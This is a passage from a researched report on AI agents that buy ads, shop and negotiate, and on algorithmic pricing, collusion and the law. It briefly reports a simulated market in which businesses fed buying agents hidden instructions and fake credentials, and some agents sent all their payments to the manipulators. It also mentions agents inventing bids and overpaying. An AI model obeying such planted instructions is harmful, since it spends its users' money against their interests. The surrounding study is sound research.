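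AdExchanger's *Google Touts Its AI Ad Tech Adoption And New AI Max Features* (2026) reports that four million advertisers used Performance Max, Google's most automated campaign type, in April 2026, up from one million a year earlier. AI Max, a newer product for search ads, had "hundreds of thousands". These figures count advertisers and can't be converted into a share of spending. Google planned to start moving some older types of campaign to AI Max automatically in September 2026, so later counts may include many advertisers who never chose it.

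Amazon's ad revenue was $19.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to PPC Land's *Rival agentic ad protocols overlap on 13 functions, IAB Tech Lab says* (2026), but that total doesn't separate automated campaigns from manual ones.

Estimates of AI's share of the whole advertising market vary widely with the definition. The research firm Madison and Wall forecast that "AI-powered" advertising would reach $57 billion in the US in 2026, or 12% of all ad spending, according to the marketing site Visionary Marketing (2026). The research company Gartner (2026) predicts 80% by 2028, but it counts all spending through self-serve platforms where AI materially influences buying, cost and results. That could include a campaign that a person runs by hand.

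### Agents that plan and buy campaigns

Autobidding automates one decision within a campaign. The agents that advertising companies launched in 2026 can take a brief in ordinary language, choose where to advertise, negotiate a price and place the order. These abilities put them at level 4.

PubMatic, a company that sells ad space for publishers, ran an early US test in December 2025 with the agency Butler/Till and an agent based on Anthropic's Claude. PPC Land's *IAB Europe webinar shows Europe's agentic ad ecosystem coming alive* reports PubMatic's claim that the campaign delivered 40% more impressions than comparable campaigns. PubMatic had an obvious interest in a flattering comparison. By mid-2026 it had delivered more than 80 fully autonomous campaigns since January, up from just over 30 a quarter earlier (PubMatic, 2026). These counts don't show how much was spent, and each campaign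 could have cost a few hundred dollars or several million. A PubMatic press release on Business Wire also describes a TV campaign in the Netherlands in which the whole purchase ran from agent to agent.

Two competing standards set out how such agents should deal with each other. A coalition including Yahoo and PubMatic launched the Ad Context Protocol (AdCP) in October 2025. The newsletter systemsthatdecide, in *The most consequential document in advertising right now*, explains how a purchase works:

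1. A publisher posts its available ad space and conditions at a standard web address.
2. The buyer's agent reads them and contacts the seller's agent.
3. It asks for space that fits the advertiser's brief.
4. It confirms the purchase, having logged its reasoning at every step.

The other standard, AAMP, comes from IAB Tech Lab, the online ad industry's technical standards body. The two overlap on 13 functions, including price negotiation and human approval before money is spent. In April 2026 AAMP added deals that fix price and volume in advance and bypass the open auction, which created a new risk that negotiating agents would make up prices. According to PPC Land's *AI agents buy like TV buyers* (2026), a July update added a field recording where each price came from, to stop buying agents from inventing bids when they had no market data.

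Actual spending through these agents appears tiny. Michael Barrett runs Magnite, another company that sells ad space for publishers. In July 2026 he said the forecasts he had heard for 2027 ranged from almost nothing to $600–700 million, according to PPC Land's *Magnite CEO caps 2027 agentic ad spend near $700M* (2026). The top of that range is less than 1% of Advantage+'s current annual rate. Barrett's caution is fairly credible because Magnite sells tools for these agents and would benefit from optimism. He described the industry as still in a "discovery phase", with one buyer dealing with one seller at a time.

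Interest in using AI agents to buy ads is well ahead of actual use. Two-thirds of the ad buyers in IAB's *2026 Outlook Study* (2026) were focusing on agents for buying ads or running campaigns. But PPC Land cites a survey of agencies in which 46% used AI agents, and only 22% of those, or about a tenth of all the agencies, used them for media-buying strategy.

In May 2026, agents in the US paid an average of $6.13 per thousand impressions, about 12% less than the $6.95 paid by conventional buyers, according to the analytics company DataBeat. Agents also took part in 86% fewer auctions. They may have found better deals, bought less desirable space, or faced less competition. DataBeat's figures don't show which of these explains the lower price, or whether the ads worked.

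### When bidders learn to keep prices low

Colluding sellers raise prices, but advertisers are buyers, so collusion among them would push bids below the competitive level. Advertisers would pay less for ads, and publishers and platforms would lose revenue.

*Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (Banchio and Skrzypacz, 2022) tested whether simple software could learn to do this. Two Q-learning algorithms bid repeatedly for an item worth 1 to each of them. They could choose any of 19 bids from 0.05 to 0.95, and the competitive outcome was for both to bid 0.95. Unlike the pricing algorithms of Calvano and colleagues, they didn't remember the previous round, so each kept only one profit estimate per bid. The researchers ran most settings 1,000 times, with a million auctions in each run.

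| Auction | What bidders learned after each auction | Usual final price |
|---|---|---|
| Second-price | Their own result | 0.95 |
| First-price | Their own result | 0.24 on average |
| First-price | Also the lowest bid that would have won | About 0.90 |

The second row shows a loss of about three-quarters of the seller's revenue. The researchers traced it to how the algorithms respond after one of them experiments. Suppose both are bidding 0.30 and one tries 0.35. It now wins every time, so the other tries different bids and eventually settles on 0.35 too. Each then wins half the auctions, as before, but pays more. Both still have a high estimate of the payoff from bidding 0.30, based on earlier auctions, so they tend to drift back down. In a second-price auction, this tendency disappears because the winner pays its rival's bid and saves nothing by lowering its own.

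Revealing the lowest bid that would have won also stops the drift. If the rival bid 0.35, the algorithm can use that figure to calculate that 0.30 would have lost, and it lowers its estimate for 0.30 without trying it. Google began giving buyers this information when it switched to first-price auctions in 2019.

This is good evidence that small details of an auction can matter a lot, but weaker evidence that real advertisers' software keeps prices low. The low bids don't depend on punishment, so they fall outside the narrower definition of collusion. A better bidder could also exploit them. If both bid 0.25, each earns 0.375 per auction on average, but a bidder that raised its bid to 0.30 would earn 0.70 until its rival reacted. Adding a third learning bidder made low prices harder to sustain, although they returned when the algorithms put more weight on future profit. *Revenue in First-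 and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) ties the result to specific algorithms used by evenly matched bidders. Fish and colleagues have since tested language models in a similar first-price auction.

Commercial autobidders also often have a different goal from the algorithms in the experiment, which maximised profit. Many advertisers ask for as many sales as possible at or below a target average cost. *Model Monotonicity in Autobidding Auctions* (2026) shows that if such a bidder has no budget limit and uses a single multiplier in a first-price auction, it should bid its full target for every expected sale. If its budget is tight, it can gain by bidding less, because lower prices let it buy more ads.

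### When the platform also runs the bidder

Both independent companies and the platforms that run the auctions sell autobidding software. A platform earns more when advertisers spend more, and its software sets their bids.

This can hurt an advertiser even when the software follows its instructions. Suppose the boot shop keeps 30 cents of every dollar of sales before paying for ads. With the multiplier at 0.35, it makes $540 − $370 = $170 a day. At 0.45, it makes $690 − $590 = $100. If the owner had asked for a return of 3.8 instead of 4, the software would have stayed at 0.45, because the average return there is 3.9. The platform would have collected $220 more a day, and the shop would have earned $70 less. The extra impressions on the news site brought in only $500 of sales for that $220, but better returns elsewhere kept the average above the target.

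Software that maximised profit would avoid this. Aggarwal and colleagues give an innocent reason for the other goal: many advertisers find it hard to put a money value on a click or a sign-up. The goal still suits the platform, since software pursuing it often spends until it reaches the budget or the return limit.

The platform may also predict what each impression is worth and report the resulting sales. If its predictions were slightly too optimistic, bids would rise, and an advertiser who relied on the platform's own reports might not notice. Gartner advises marketing chiefs to strengthen independent measurement.

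The available evidence doesn't show that platforms exploit this position. In Digiday's *‘CPC pain is real’*, one ad buyer said that clients who used AI Max to expand were spending 7–10% more a year because of it, but that it reached searches they hadn't previously bid on. Meta's average price per ad rose by 12% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, which could reflect higher bids for the same results or ads that worked better. Platforms also have a reason to keep advertisers happy, because dissatisfied ones can spend elsewhere, though this reason is weaker where a platform has few close substitutes.

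Like RealPage, a platform's autobidder works for many competitors at once, but the platform earns less when ad prices are low, so it has no reason to coordinate lower bids among its advertisers. An independent bidding company that served several rival advertisers would have more reason to do so. The distinction between the two is also becoming less clear, because companies that sell ad space for publishers now offer agents to buyers too, as AdExchanger's *Magnite Doesn’t Want To Be A DSP* describes.

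### What carries over to shops and other goods markets

The importance of feedback carries over best to other markets. Banchio and Skrzypacz point to a similar result in a pricing simulation by Asker and colleagues. Algorithms that worked out what every possible price would have earned competed prices down to cost, while those that learned only from the price they had charged kept prices high. How a seller's software learns may therefore matter as much as whether the seller uses it. But Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that software with a memory could use the extra information to sustain collusion, which is also the risk with Germany's public fuel prices.

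Pricing agents could also spread by default in other markets. Meta changed a standard setting, and Google planned to move existing campaigns to a new product. An online marketplace could similarly turn on a pricing agent for thousands of small sellers who had never looked for one.

The speed of learning is much less likely to transfer to goods markets. An advertiser that enters 5,000 auctions a day reaches a million in about 200 days, and few shops change a price nearly that often. Goods markets also usually lack an auctioneer with a strong interest in stopping collusion. An ad platform loses money when bids are too low, and it can change its rules, as Google did. Shoppers who pay too much can't change the rules, and a marketplace that takes a percentage of each sale may gain from higher prices.

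Ad spending also doesn't count directly toward the threshold for systemic collusion risk, however automated advertising becomes, because the threshold is based on consumer spending and companies buy the ads.

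## Agents that buy: shopping and company procurement

Advertisers routinely let software buy for them, but households have only just begun to. An agent-to-agent market needs buying agents, however many sellers use pricing agents. Published figures on AI shopping differ enormously. Salesforce's *AI and agents account for $262 billion of 2025 holiday spend* covers online sales worldwide in November and December 2025. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026), citing the *New York Times*, reports that the payment company Stripe recorded about $20 million of orders placed by AI agents over the 2026 Black Friday weekend. Both figures could be accurate because they count different things.

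### Three measures of AI shopping

An order is agent-placed only if the AI completes the purchase itself. If someone asks ChatGPT which espresso machine to buy, follows a link to a shop and pays there, the AI has sent the shop a visitor and influenced a sale, but the customer placed the order.

| Measure | What it counts | Recent figure |
|---|---|---|
| Visits sent by AI | People who click through to a shop from an AI assistant | Under 1% of retailers' web traffic |
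| Sales AI influenced | Purchases in which AI played any part | $262 billion over the 2025 holidays |
| Agent-placed orders | Purchases that an AI agent completed | About $20 million through Stripe over the 2026 Black Friday weekend |

*Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports the figure for visits, which comes from an analysis by the consultancy Bain. Adobe found that AI-driven visits to US shopping sites rose by more than 800% in the year to Black Friday 2025, according to *Agentic AI Turned a Corner on Black Friday* (Nawrocki, 2025), but visits that start from almost nothing can grow ninefold and still be a very small share of the total.

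Agents also visit online shops directly, mostly to browse. *AI shopping traffic quadruples in commercetools Black Week* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that traffic from shopping agents on one company's retail platform rose fourfold in a month. But the security company HUMAN Security found that attempts to pay or check out made up only a little over 2% of the agent traffic it saw during the 2025 Black Friday weekend.

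Influenced sales are the broadest measure. Salesforce's $262 billion is 20% of the $1.29 trillion it estimates people spent online over those two months. It attributes these sales partly to personalised recommendations, so the total may include shoppers who clicked on a suggested product and never used a chatbot. Salesforce sells AI agents to retailers, and it extrapolates from its own data to the whole industry.

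The two headline figures also cover different periods, so a fairer comparison uses Cyber Week, the days around Black Friday. Salesforce credited AI and agents with $67 billion of global sales in that week of 2025, according to Chain Store Age's *How AI, mobile devices and deals helped Cyber Week 2025 break records*. Stripe handles only some of the world's payments, but even if it processed a tenth of all agent-placed orders in 2026, those orders would total $200 million, or 0.3% of Salesforce's figure. A forecaster who used influenced sales to measure purchases by agents would overstate them by a factor of several hundred.

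### How many orders agents placed

Stripe processed more than $40 billion in 578 million transactions over the same weekend in 2025, according to FF News' *Businesses on Stripe Processed More Than $40 Billion*. Agents' $20 million in 2026 is about 0.05% of that. Their share of Stripe's 2026 total is probably a little lower, since that total has likely grown.

Agents place larger orders than ordinary shoppers, so their share of orders is smaller than their share of spending. The fraud-prevention company Forter tracks agents' purchases at the shops it serves. Its *Agentic BFCM 2026* (2026) gives an average of $218 for an agent-placed order and $98 for an ordinary one. If Stripe's agent orders were the same size as Forter's, there were about 92,000 of them, or one for every 6,300 transactions of the previous year. This estimate is rough because it combines data from two companies and two years.

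Forter also found that agents placed 197 times as many orders during Cyber Week 2026 as in the previous peak season. It doesn't publish order numbers for either year, so the multiple can't be converted into a share of sales. Meta's Muse, a personal agent that launched in September 2026, placed 53% of agents' orders in the week to 29 November, while Grok placed 19% and ChatGPT 18%. A tiny starting point explains much more of the increase than Muse's launch does, since orders would have grown about ninetyfold even without Muse.

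Forter's *Agentic Commerce* shows that the company has a commercial interest in these numbers. It sells merchants services for dealing with AI agents, and its holiday data appears alongside advice not to block the agents. Its definition is strict, though, and counts only orders that an agent completed, from finding the product to paying for it.

Stripe also profits when agents shop, and its data shows a similar rise. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Had Their Biggest Shopping Day Ever on Black Friday* that spending through agents was 95% higher on Black Friday than on the previous Friday, and that a third of the shoppers who used an agent that day were doing so for the first time. People buy more of everything on Black Friday, so one week's growth is a poor guide to the trend. Brian Stempeck, whose company Evertune tracks how AI models portray brands, called the growth "definitely disappointing",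 but Stripe's head of economic research, Ernie Tedeschi, was happy with it and pointed out that the technology was three months old.

### Two ways to check out

Some agents buy through a commerce protocol, a shared format for exchanging order details directly with shops that support it. OpenAI's is the Agentic Commerce Protocol and Google's is the Universal Commerce Protocol. The agent sends the shop's system the items and delivery address, the system returns the total including tax and delivery, and the agent supplies a payment token.

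Other agents operate the shop's ordinary web pages, as a person would. Muse is one of them. PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp* describes it as running on its own virtual machine with its own browser. If a shopper has connected it to Link, Stripe's digital wallet, a purchase goes roughly like this:

1. Muse opens the shop's website, finds the product and puts it in the basket.
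2. It fills in the delivery details and works out the total.
3. It asks the shopper to approve that total in the chat.
4. If the shop accepts Link, the wallet pays with the shopper's saved method. Otherwise Link issues a single-use card for the approved purchase, and Muse pays with that.

According to Stripe, Muse never sees the shopper's real payment details. The shopper must also approve the total before any purchase goes through. That requirement may soon change. Shopifreaks' *Stripe introduces Link, a consumer digital wallet* (2026) reports that Stripe plans to let users set spending limits, and in November 2026 OpenAI announced a wallet that lets agents pay within limits the customer sets. An agent that could spend up to $300 on a coat without asking again would have about as much decision-making power as a level 3 pricing agent.

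By either route, the agent normally pays the price the shop displays or looks elsewhere. Very little consumer shopping by agents involves negotiation.

Among the agent orders Forter tracked, the share placed through shops' own pages rather than through a protocol rose from 15% in the week of 7 September to 80% in the week of 23 November. Total agent orders grew about sixteenfold over roughly the same period, so protocol orders grew about fourfold while orders through shops' pages grew more than eightyfold. The agents that spread fastest were those that could buy from shops that had made no changes for them. A forecast based on how many shops had adopted a protocol would have missed most of this growth.

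### Trust, mistakes and who pays for them

Many people use AI when they shop, but far fewer trust it to buy for them. One in five shoppers started their Cyber Week shopping with AI in 2026, according to The Agile Brand Guide's *The First Agentic Holiday Season* (2026). Wahba reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trust generative AI to handle transactions for them.

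Their caution is reasonable. In autumn 2026 Visa told 22 personal AI agents to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, and gave each agent 15 shopping trips. Only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents misunderstood what the shopper wanted or failed to ask an obvious question, such as whether the television had to work with a games console. Visa is building payment systems for agents, so it had little reason to make them look bad. However, the test covered only three products, and agents may do better at reordering a familiar brand of coffee.

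If an agent buys the wrong laptop from an honest shop, the customer can usually return it. If a fake shop fools the agent, a single-use card limits the customer's loss to the approved amount. US law caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use at $50, but a payment that the customer approved in a chat may not count as unauthorised, even if the agent misdescribed the seller. Landymore links to a November 2026 TechCrunch report that more banks were telling customers who use AI agents that they would be on their own, even after a hack. If banks keep to that position, shoppers will have good reason to limit agents to small purchases from shops they know.

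Some people may also not want an agent to shop for them. Bryan MacDonald, a marketing director, told the *New York Times* that shopping is "not really a problem to be solved". This is more plausible for clothes than for printer ink or car insurance, so agents may take over a large share of dull purchases while people keep choosing their own clothes.

### Shops that block agents

Shops also decide whether agents can buy from them. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) describes four policies:

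| Retailer | Policy on outside agents |
|---|---|
| QVC | Lets them complete purchases |
| Walmart | Lets shoppers pick products in Google's Gemini, then its own agent, Sparky, takes over the basket |
| Tapestry | Sells through Google's AI tools but keeps agents off its own checkout |
| Amazon | Blocks them while building its own |

Anyone counting agent-to-agent sales could wrongly include orders placed through Sparky, Walmart's shopping assistant. Sparky may complete an order for a customer, but Walmart controls it, so the sale has no independent buying agent even when Walmart's software also sets the price.

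Amazon's policy matters most because of Amazon's size. PYMNTS reports that 59.7% of US consumers' most recent AI-assisted purchases ended on Amazon's own website. The policy makes it hard for agents to complete purchases at the shop where AI-assisted shoppers buy most often.

Amazon has a strong financial reason to keep shopping agents out. Its search results mix paid listings with ordinary ones, but a shopper who sends an agent sees only a short list of products (Candelon, Andres and Manchon, 2026, *AI agents are deciding who captures the value*). Advertisers would presumably pay Amazon less for listings that only software sees. Shoppers could benefit from avoiding the adverts, but they would have to trust that nobody had paid for a place on the agent's list.

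### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon also sued Perplexity, an AI company whose web browser, Comet, has a built-in assistant that can find and order products. Amazon argued that the assistant entered its shop without permission while disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser. A federal judge in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction barring Comet from the password-protected parts of Amazon's site while the case continues. That order was on hold by early April 2026, according to Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026).

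On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit appeals court cancelled the injunction. Amazon had relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. Both depend on who "accesses" a computer. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the court as saying that the assistant takes screenshots of the browser, sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next. The judges reasoned that the assistant acts only when a user directs it, so the user accesses Amazon's computers. Amazon was therefore unlikely to win these claims against Perplexity. The court declined to rehear the appeal in September, and the underlying case continues.

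Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) sees potential protection for AI developers in the ruling, but the protection is limited. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) stresses that the court based its decision on the facts of the case. Comet works inside the user's own browser, while Muse runs on a separate machine in the cloud, so a court could find it harder to treat a Muse user as the one visiting the shop. The ruling also doesn't oblige Amazon to serve agents, and PYMNTS reported in October that Amazon was still blocking them. The decision makes it less likely that the law will stop agents from using shops' pages, but it leaves shops free to try to block them with technology.

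### How a supplier negotiation agent works

Companies buy far more than they can carefully negotiate. A large retailer may have tens of thousands of suppliers, and paying someone to bargain for two days over a small cleaning contract can cost more than the discount saves. A negotiation agent makes these small contracts worth negotiating.

Suppose a supermarket chain spends $500,000 a year on shopping trolleys and pays the supplier 30 days after delivery. The chain tells its agent to improve the deal by at least $5,000 a year, but forbids it to ask for more than 60 days to pay or commit to more than two years.

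To compare offers, the agent needs a money value for each term. If the chain borrows at 8% a year, paying 30 days later is worth

$500,000 × 8% × 30 ÷ 365 ≈ $3,300 a year

Suppose the chain also considers that a two-year commitment costs it $2,000 a year in lost flexibility. The negotiation might then go as follows:

| Offer from | Discount | Payment | Contract | Value to the chain per year | Response |
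|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 3% | 60 days | 1 year | $18,300 | Supplier refuses |
| Supplier | 0.5% | 30 days | 1 year | $2,500 | Agent refuses |
| Agent | 1% | 60 days | 2 years | $6,300 | Supplier accepts |

The final offer gives the chain $5,000 from the discount and $3,300 from later payment, minus $2,000 for the commitment. If the supplier borrows at 5%, waiting an extra 30 days costs it about $2,100, which brings the cost of the deal to about $7,100 a year. The supplier should accept if a guaranteed second year is worth more than that. Both companies can gain because they value the terms differently, and they would miss that gain if they haggled over price alone.

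A company that uses such a level 4 agent can have a manager sign the final contract or let the agent close any deal within its limits. As with the newsroom vending machine, the agent shouldn't be able to change those limits.

### Walmart's automated negotiations

The best-known user is Walmart, which works with Pactum, a negotiation software company. Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues described the first trial in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2022. In 2021, Walmart's Canadian business invited 89 suppliers of things it uses rather than resells, such as equipment and services, to negotiate by text with Pactum's chatbot. The chatbot reached agreement with 64% of them, against a target of 20%, and negotiations took 11 days on average. Walmart saved 1.5% on the spending involved and got more time to pay. In April 2023, Bloomberg reported that Walmart had extended the system to other countries,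 reached agreement with 68% of the suppliers it approached, and saved 3% on average.

Walmart supplied these numbers, and some of its employees helped write the article. The trial had no comparison group. Some of these suppliers had probably never faced a serious request for better terms, and might have given a human buyer 1.5% as well. The high rate of agreement is more informative because it shows that most suppliers in the trial were willing to make a deal with software.

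The trial predates ChatGPT, so it is a poor guide to what negotiation agents can do now. It also provides little evidence of how common they are. Companies rarely disclose what share of their purchasing goes through such agents, and a vendor's list of famous customers doesn't show whether each customer uses the agents for half its contracts or a few dozen.

### Agents on both sides

Walmart's agent negotiated with people rather than other agents. Confirmed commercial purchases with agents on both sides are rare, and the Dutch television campaign that PubMatic describes is one of the few.

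Travel may be closer to an agent-to-agent market than other consumer goods are. Airlines' revenue management software already works roughly at level 3, so when Muse books a flight, software makes the choices for both buyer and seller, though the two don't negotiate. Agents' travel orders on Forter's network averaged $509, more than twice their overall average of $237 between September and November. But agents would need to make a far larger share of bookings before air travel met the definition.

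In Anthropic's Project Deal, Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees, who each had $100 to spend. The agents agreed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the items. In parallel versions of the market, Anthropic gave some people a stronger model and others a weaker one. Those with the stronger model got better prices, but those with the weaker one didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. The participants were colleagues trading small items, with an average deal of about $22, and no professional seller was trying to exploit them. If ordinary shoppers also failed to notice, they might keep using an agent that bargained badly.

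Researchers can simulate larger purchases without risking anyone's money. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Zhu, Sun and colleagues had language models bargain over real products, including electronics and cars. The buyer's agent had a budget and the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. Some models consistently got better deals than others. Buyers' agents sometimes agreed to pay more than their budget, and sellers' agents sometimes sold below wholesale cost. A fixed spending limit in the payment system would stop a buyer's agent from exceeding its budget, but not from overpaying within it.

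Those negotiations were between one buyer and one seller. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a whole market that Microsoft researchers simulated. Each customer's agent received a request, such as a meal with particular dishes, and had to search for businesses, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, compare proposals and pay. One set of experiments had 100 customers and 300 businesses. The researchers scored the result by how much customers valued what they received, minus what they paid.

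The best models came close to the highest possible score only when the search tool gave them ideal results. Performance fell sharply as the market grew. Agents also tended to accept the first proposal they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as advantageous as a better offer. Suppose one restaurant's agent immediately offers a meal for $30 and another offers the same meal for $24 a few seconds later. A buyer's agent with this bias will often pay $30, so the cheaper restaurant gains little from its lower price.

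The researchers also had some businesses try to manipulate customers' agents, for example with fake credentials or hidden instructions. Some models largely ignored the tricks, while the most vulnerable sent all their payments to the manipulative businesses. Much stronger models have appeared since, and they may be harder to manipulate. Microsoft made the simulator open source, so researchers can repeat the tests on new models.

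## What pushes sellers to delegate prices and what holds them back

Buying agents still place so few orders that most sellers can ignore them when deciding how to set prices. A seller moves from recommendations or fixed rules (levels 1 and 2) to a pricing agent (levels 3 and 4) mainly because it expects to earn more or to spend less on pricing. But it then has to connect the agent to its systems, bear the losses from the agent's mistakes, and risk angry customers and lawsuits.

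### When a pricing agent pays for itself

Suppose a pricing agent would raise an online shop's profit by 0.5% of sales compared with its current software, before counting mistakes that cost 0.1% of sales in an average year. Subscribing to the agent, connecting it and supervising it costs $10,000 a year however much the shop sells. The agent pays for itself if yearly sales are above

break-even sales = fixed cost ÷ (extra profit rate − loss rate) = $10,000 ÷ (0.5% − 0.1%) = $2.5 million

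| Change to the example | Break-even sales per year |
|---|---|
| None | $2.5 million |
| The fixed cost halves | $1.25 million |
| Losses from mistakes halve | $2.2 million |
| The agent adds only 0.2% of sales, because the current software is good | $10 million |

The numbers are invented, but they show why large sellers have the most to gain at first. A seller whose current software works well may have little reason to change, even if the agent is cheap.

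### Evidence that delegation raises profits

Companies that use AI for pricing tend to grow faster. The Kansas City Fed linked job postings to company accounts and found that a one-percentage-point rise in the AI share of a firm's pricing jobs predicted over 1% more growth in sales, nearly 3% more in employment and 0.3% more in markups.

The causation could easily run the other way. In the same data, firms that were already larger in 2010 were much more likely to adopt AI pricing by 2023. The employment figure is another reason for doubt, because better prices alone wouldn't make a firm's staff grow faster than its sales. Growing firms may simply hire more people of every kind, including AI pricing specialists.

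Research on business AI in general suggests the same. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds that firms that use more AI have a higher Tobin's Q, which is a company's market value relative to the cost of replacing its assets. The link is much weaker when each firm is compared with itself over time, which suggests that highly valued firms adopt AI first. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) finds that public companies in the top 5% of their industry by revenue were 11.3 percentage points more likely to adopt ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations.

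The German fuel study by Assad and colleagues gives better evidence that pricing software itself raises margins, though in two-station markets margins rose only when both stations adopted it. If other markets work similarly, the first seller to adopt gains little and later ones gain more, so adoption could start slowly and then speed up. Margins leave out the cost of the software and any lost sales, so profits may have risen less than margins did.

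*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) tested the decision to delegate in a laboratory experiment. Participants played five repeated pricing games and could adopt an algorithm that colluded when it faced a copy of itself, and they knew it could raise their profits. One version of the experiment required adopters to let the algorithm set every price for the rest of the game. The researchers found only limited evidence that the algorithm made prices more collusive. Some participants kept overriding it, and others undercut rivals who used it, which discouraged further adoption. The researchers note that the result may understate the risk, since firms that believed such software was profitable would probably adopt it more often.

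Better profits are therefore a real reason to delegate, but the measured correlations probably overstate them.

### Cheaper models and built-in tools

The CMA points out that language models give businesses access to powerful, low-cost technology for setting prices. The effect of falling model prices depends on how a seller uses the models. A shop that asked a model for a new price for each of 10,000 products every hour would make 240,000 requests a day, which would cost $2,400 at one cent each. If it instead made one request a day for each of 50 product groups, to revise the group's repricing rules, it would pay 50 cents. A tenfold fall in model prices would save the shop $2,160 a day under the first approach and 45 cents under the second.

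For many sellers, the model costs less than the systems and staff needed to use it. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* lists data infrastructure, integration and skilled staff among the upfront costs that large companies can spread over more revenue. The Kansas City Fed suspects that these costs keep small firms from adopting AI. Cheaper models will therefore speed up adoption most among sellers for whom another company has already done the integration.

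Selling platforms and pricing vendors are well placed to encourage sellers to delegate prices. Their software already has data on a seller's prices, sales and stock, so adding an agent may take the seller only a few clicks. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026) notes that some pricing platforms already include assistants based on language models. A marketplace could also turn on a pricing agent by default, as Meta did with automated ad campaigns.

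Built-in tools also influence how sellers set prices. The same paper describes an experiment where participants design pricing algorithms on a dashboard. Some start from scratch, while others see warnings about "price wars" or choose from ready-made algorithms. These features are all common in commercial products. They save effort but may also steer sellers towards higher prices, and rivals who choose from the same options may end up with the same strategy. A vendor may gain from this if it takes a share of sales revenue or if profitable customers stay longer.

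### Faster rivals and buying agents

Losing customers to faster rivals mostly pushes sellers towards level 2, since a simple repricer can respond just as quickly as an agent. In Brown and MacKay's model, differences in speed soften competition, so a slow retailer that caught up with its rivals could earn less.

Buying agents could add pressure by comparing more offers than a person would, but they don't always force prices down. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) models shoppers who misjudge products because some features catch their attention, and an AI agent that doesn't make this mistake. Depending on which sellers are on the platform, the agent's arrival can lower one seller's price and profit or, if competition from outside the platform is weak, let the platform's sellers charge and earn more. Sellers would then benefit from learning how buying agents respond to their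 prices, a task that suits a pricing agent. This will matter little until buying agents place far more orders.

### Mistakes, old systems and rules that work well enough

In Project Vend, customers talked an agent into discounts that lost money. A price floor that the agent can't change limits the damage but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose a coat costs a shop $25 and sells for $40, and the agent may not go below $28. The agent can't sell at a loss, but if every customer bargained it down to the floor, the shop's margin would fall from $15 to $3 per coat.

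This risk delays level 4 more than level 3, because an agent that only posts prices doesn't bargain with anyone. Rivals can still mislead it, for example by advertising a very low price for an item they barely have in stock. Better models should shorten the delay, but people will probably still set limits even when the agents are good.

Poor data and old equipment can also hold sellers back. If a shop's records don't show that a lamp was out of stock for two weeks, an agent may mistake the missing sales for low demand and cut the price. Shops with paper price tags can't change prices often, even if an agent recommends it. The best evidence that such problems slow adoption is indirect: large firms, which can afford to fix them, adopt first. These problems delay adoption but may not limit how far it eventually spreads, since firms replace old systems over time.

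Simple pricing rules could limit how widely sellers adopt AI agents. Someone who sells the same phone charger as ten other shops mostly needs to stay close to the lowest price, and rule-based repricing software already does that. An agent has more to offer a seller with thousands of different products, uncertain demand or stock that expires. AI is rare in the Swedish fuel records, which is consistent with such a limit but could equally reflect an early stage of adoption.

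### Customer anger

Public objections led Instacart to end its price tests, and Lombardelli and Patel suspect that worries about reputation are holding UK firms back.

Anger also leads to legislation. According to Tech Policy Press' *How States Are Taking On Algorithmic Pricing*, US state legislators introduced no bills in 2024 and 13 in 2025 against surveillance pricing, which means basing prices on a shopper's personal data. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Clean-Up on Aisle Three* (2026) counts over 100 state and federal bills in 2026. The second count covers a broader range of data-driven pricing, so comparing the two exaggerates the growth, but the number of bills is clearly rising.

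Most of this anger is about charging different people different prices. A pricing agent can avoid it by charging everyone the same, and shoppers may not know that an agent set the price. Customer anger is therefore more likely to change how sellers delegate pricing than to stop them from doing it. Concert tickets and groceries in a shortage may be exceptions, because people also resent sudden increases that apply to everyone.

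### What American law forbids

Sellers in the US are subject to antitrust rules on coordinating prices with rivals and consumer rules on the use of shoppers' personal data. Greenberg Traurig's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire* describes the main state laws.

| Law | What it forbids or requires | Whom it binds | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 325 | Bans using a shared pricing algorithm in a conspiracy, or coercing others to adopt its prices | Users and vendors in any industry | In force since January 2026 |
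| New York, disclosure rule | Requires a label on prices an algorithm sets using the shopper's personal data | Businesses that show such prices to New York consumers | In force since November 2025 |
| Maryland, Protection from Predatory Pricing Act | Bans using personal data to charge a particular shopper more for tax-exempt food | Food shops of at least 15,000 square feet and food delivery services | In force since October 2026 |
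| Connecticut, surveillance-pricing rules | Bans most prices based on personal data, with exceptions such as discounts | Retailers and delivery services; other online sellers must label increases | Starts in July 2027 |
| New Jersey, Fair Price Protection Act | Bans most grocery prices based on personal data | Anyone who sells groceries | Starts in August 2027 |

AB 325 matters most for collusion. It defines a common pricing algorithm as one that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices or other terms. That could include an ordinary Amazon repricer with many users. Using one is illegal only as part of a conspiracy or with coercion, which the law doesn't define. The law may therefore ban little that wasn't already illegal, according to Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* (2025).

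CalMatters' *AB 325* (2025) reports that stricter earlier drafts would have banned any pricing algorithm that used or was trained on competitors' non-public data, without requiring proof of a conspiracy.

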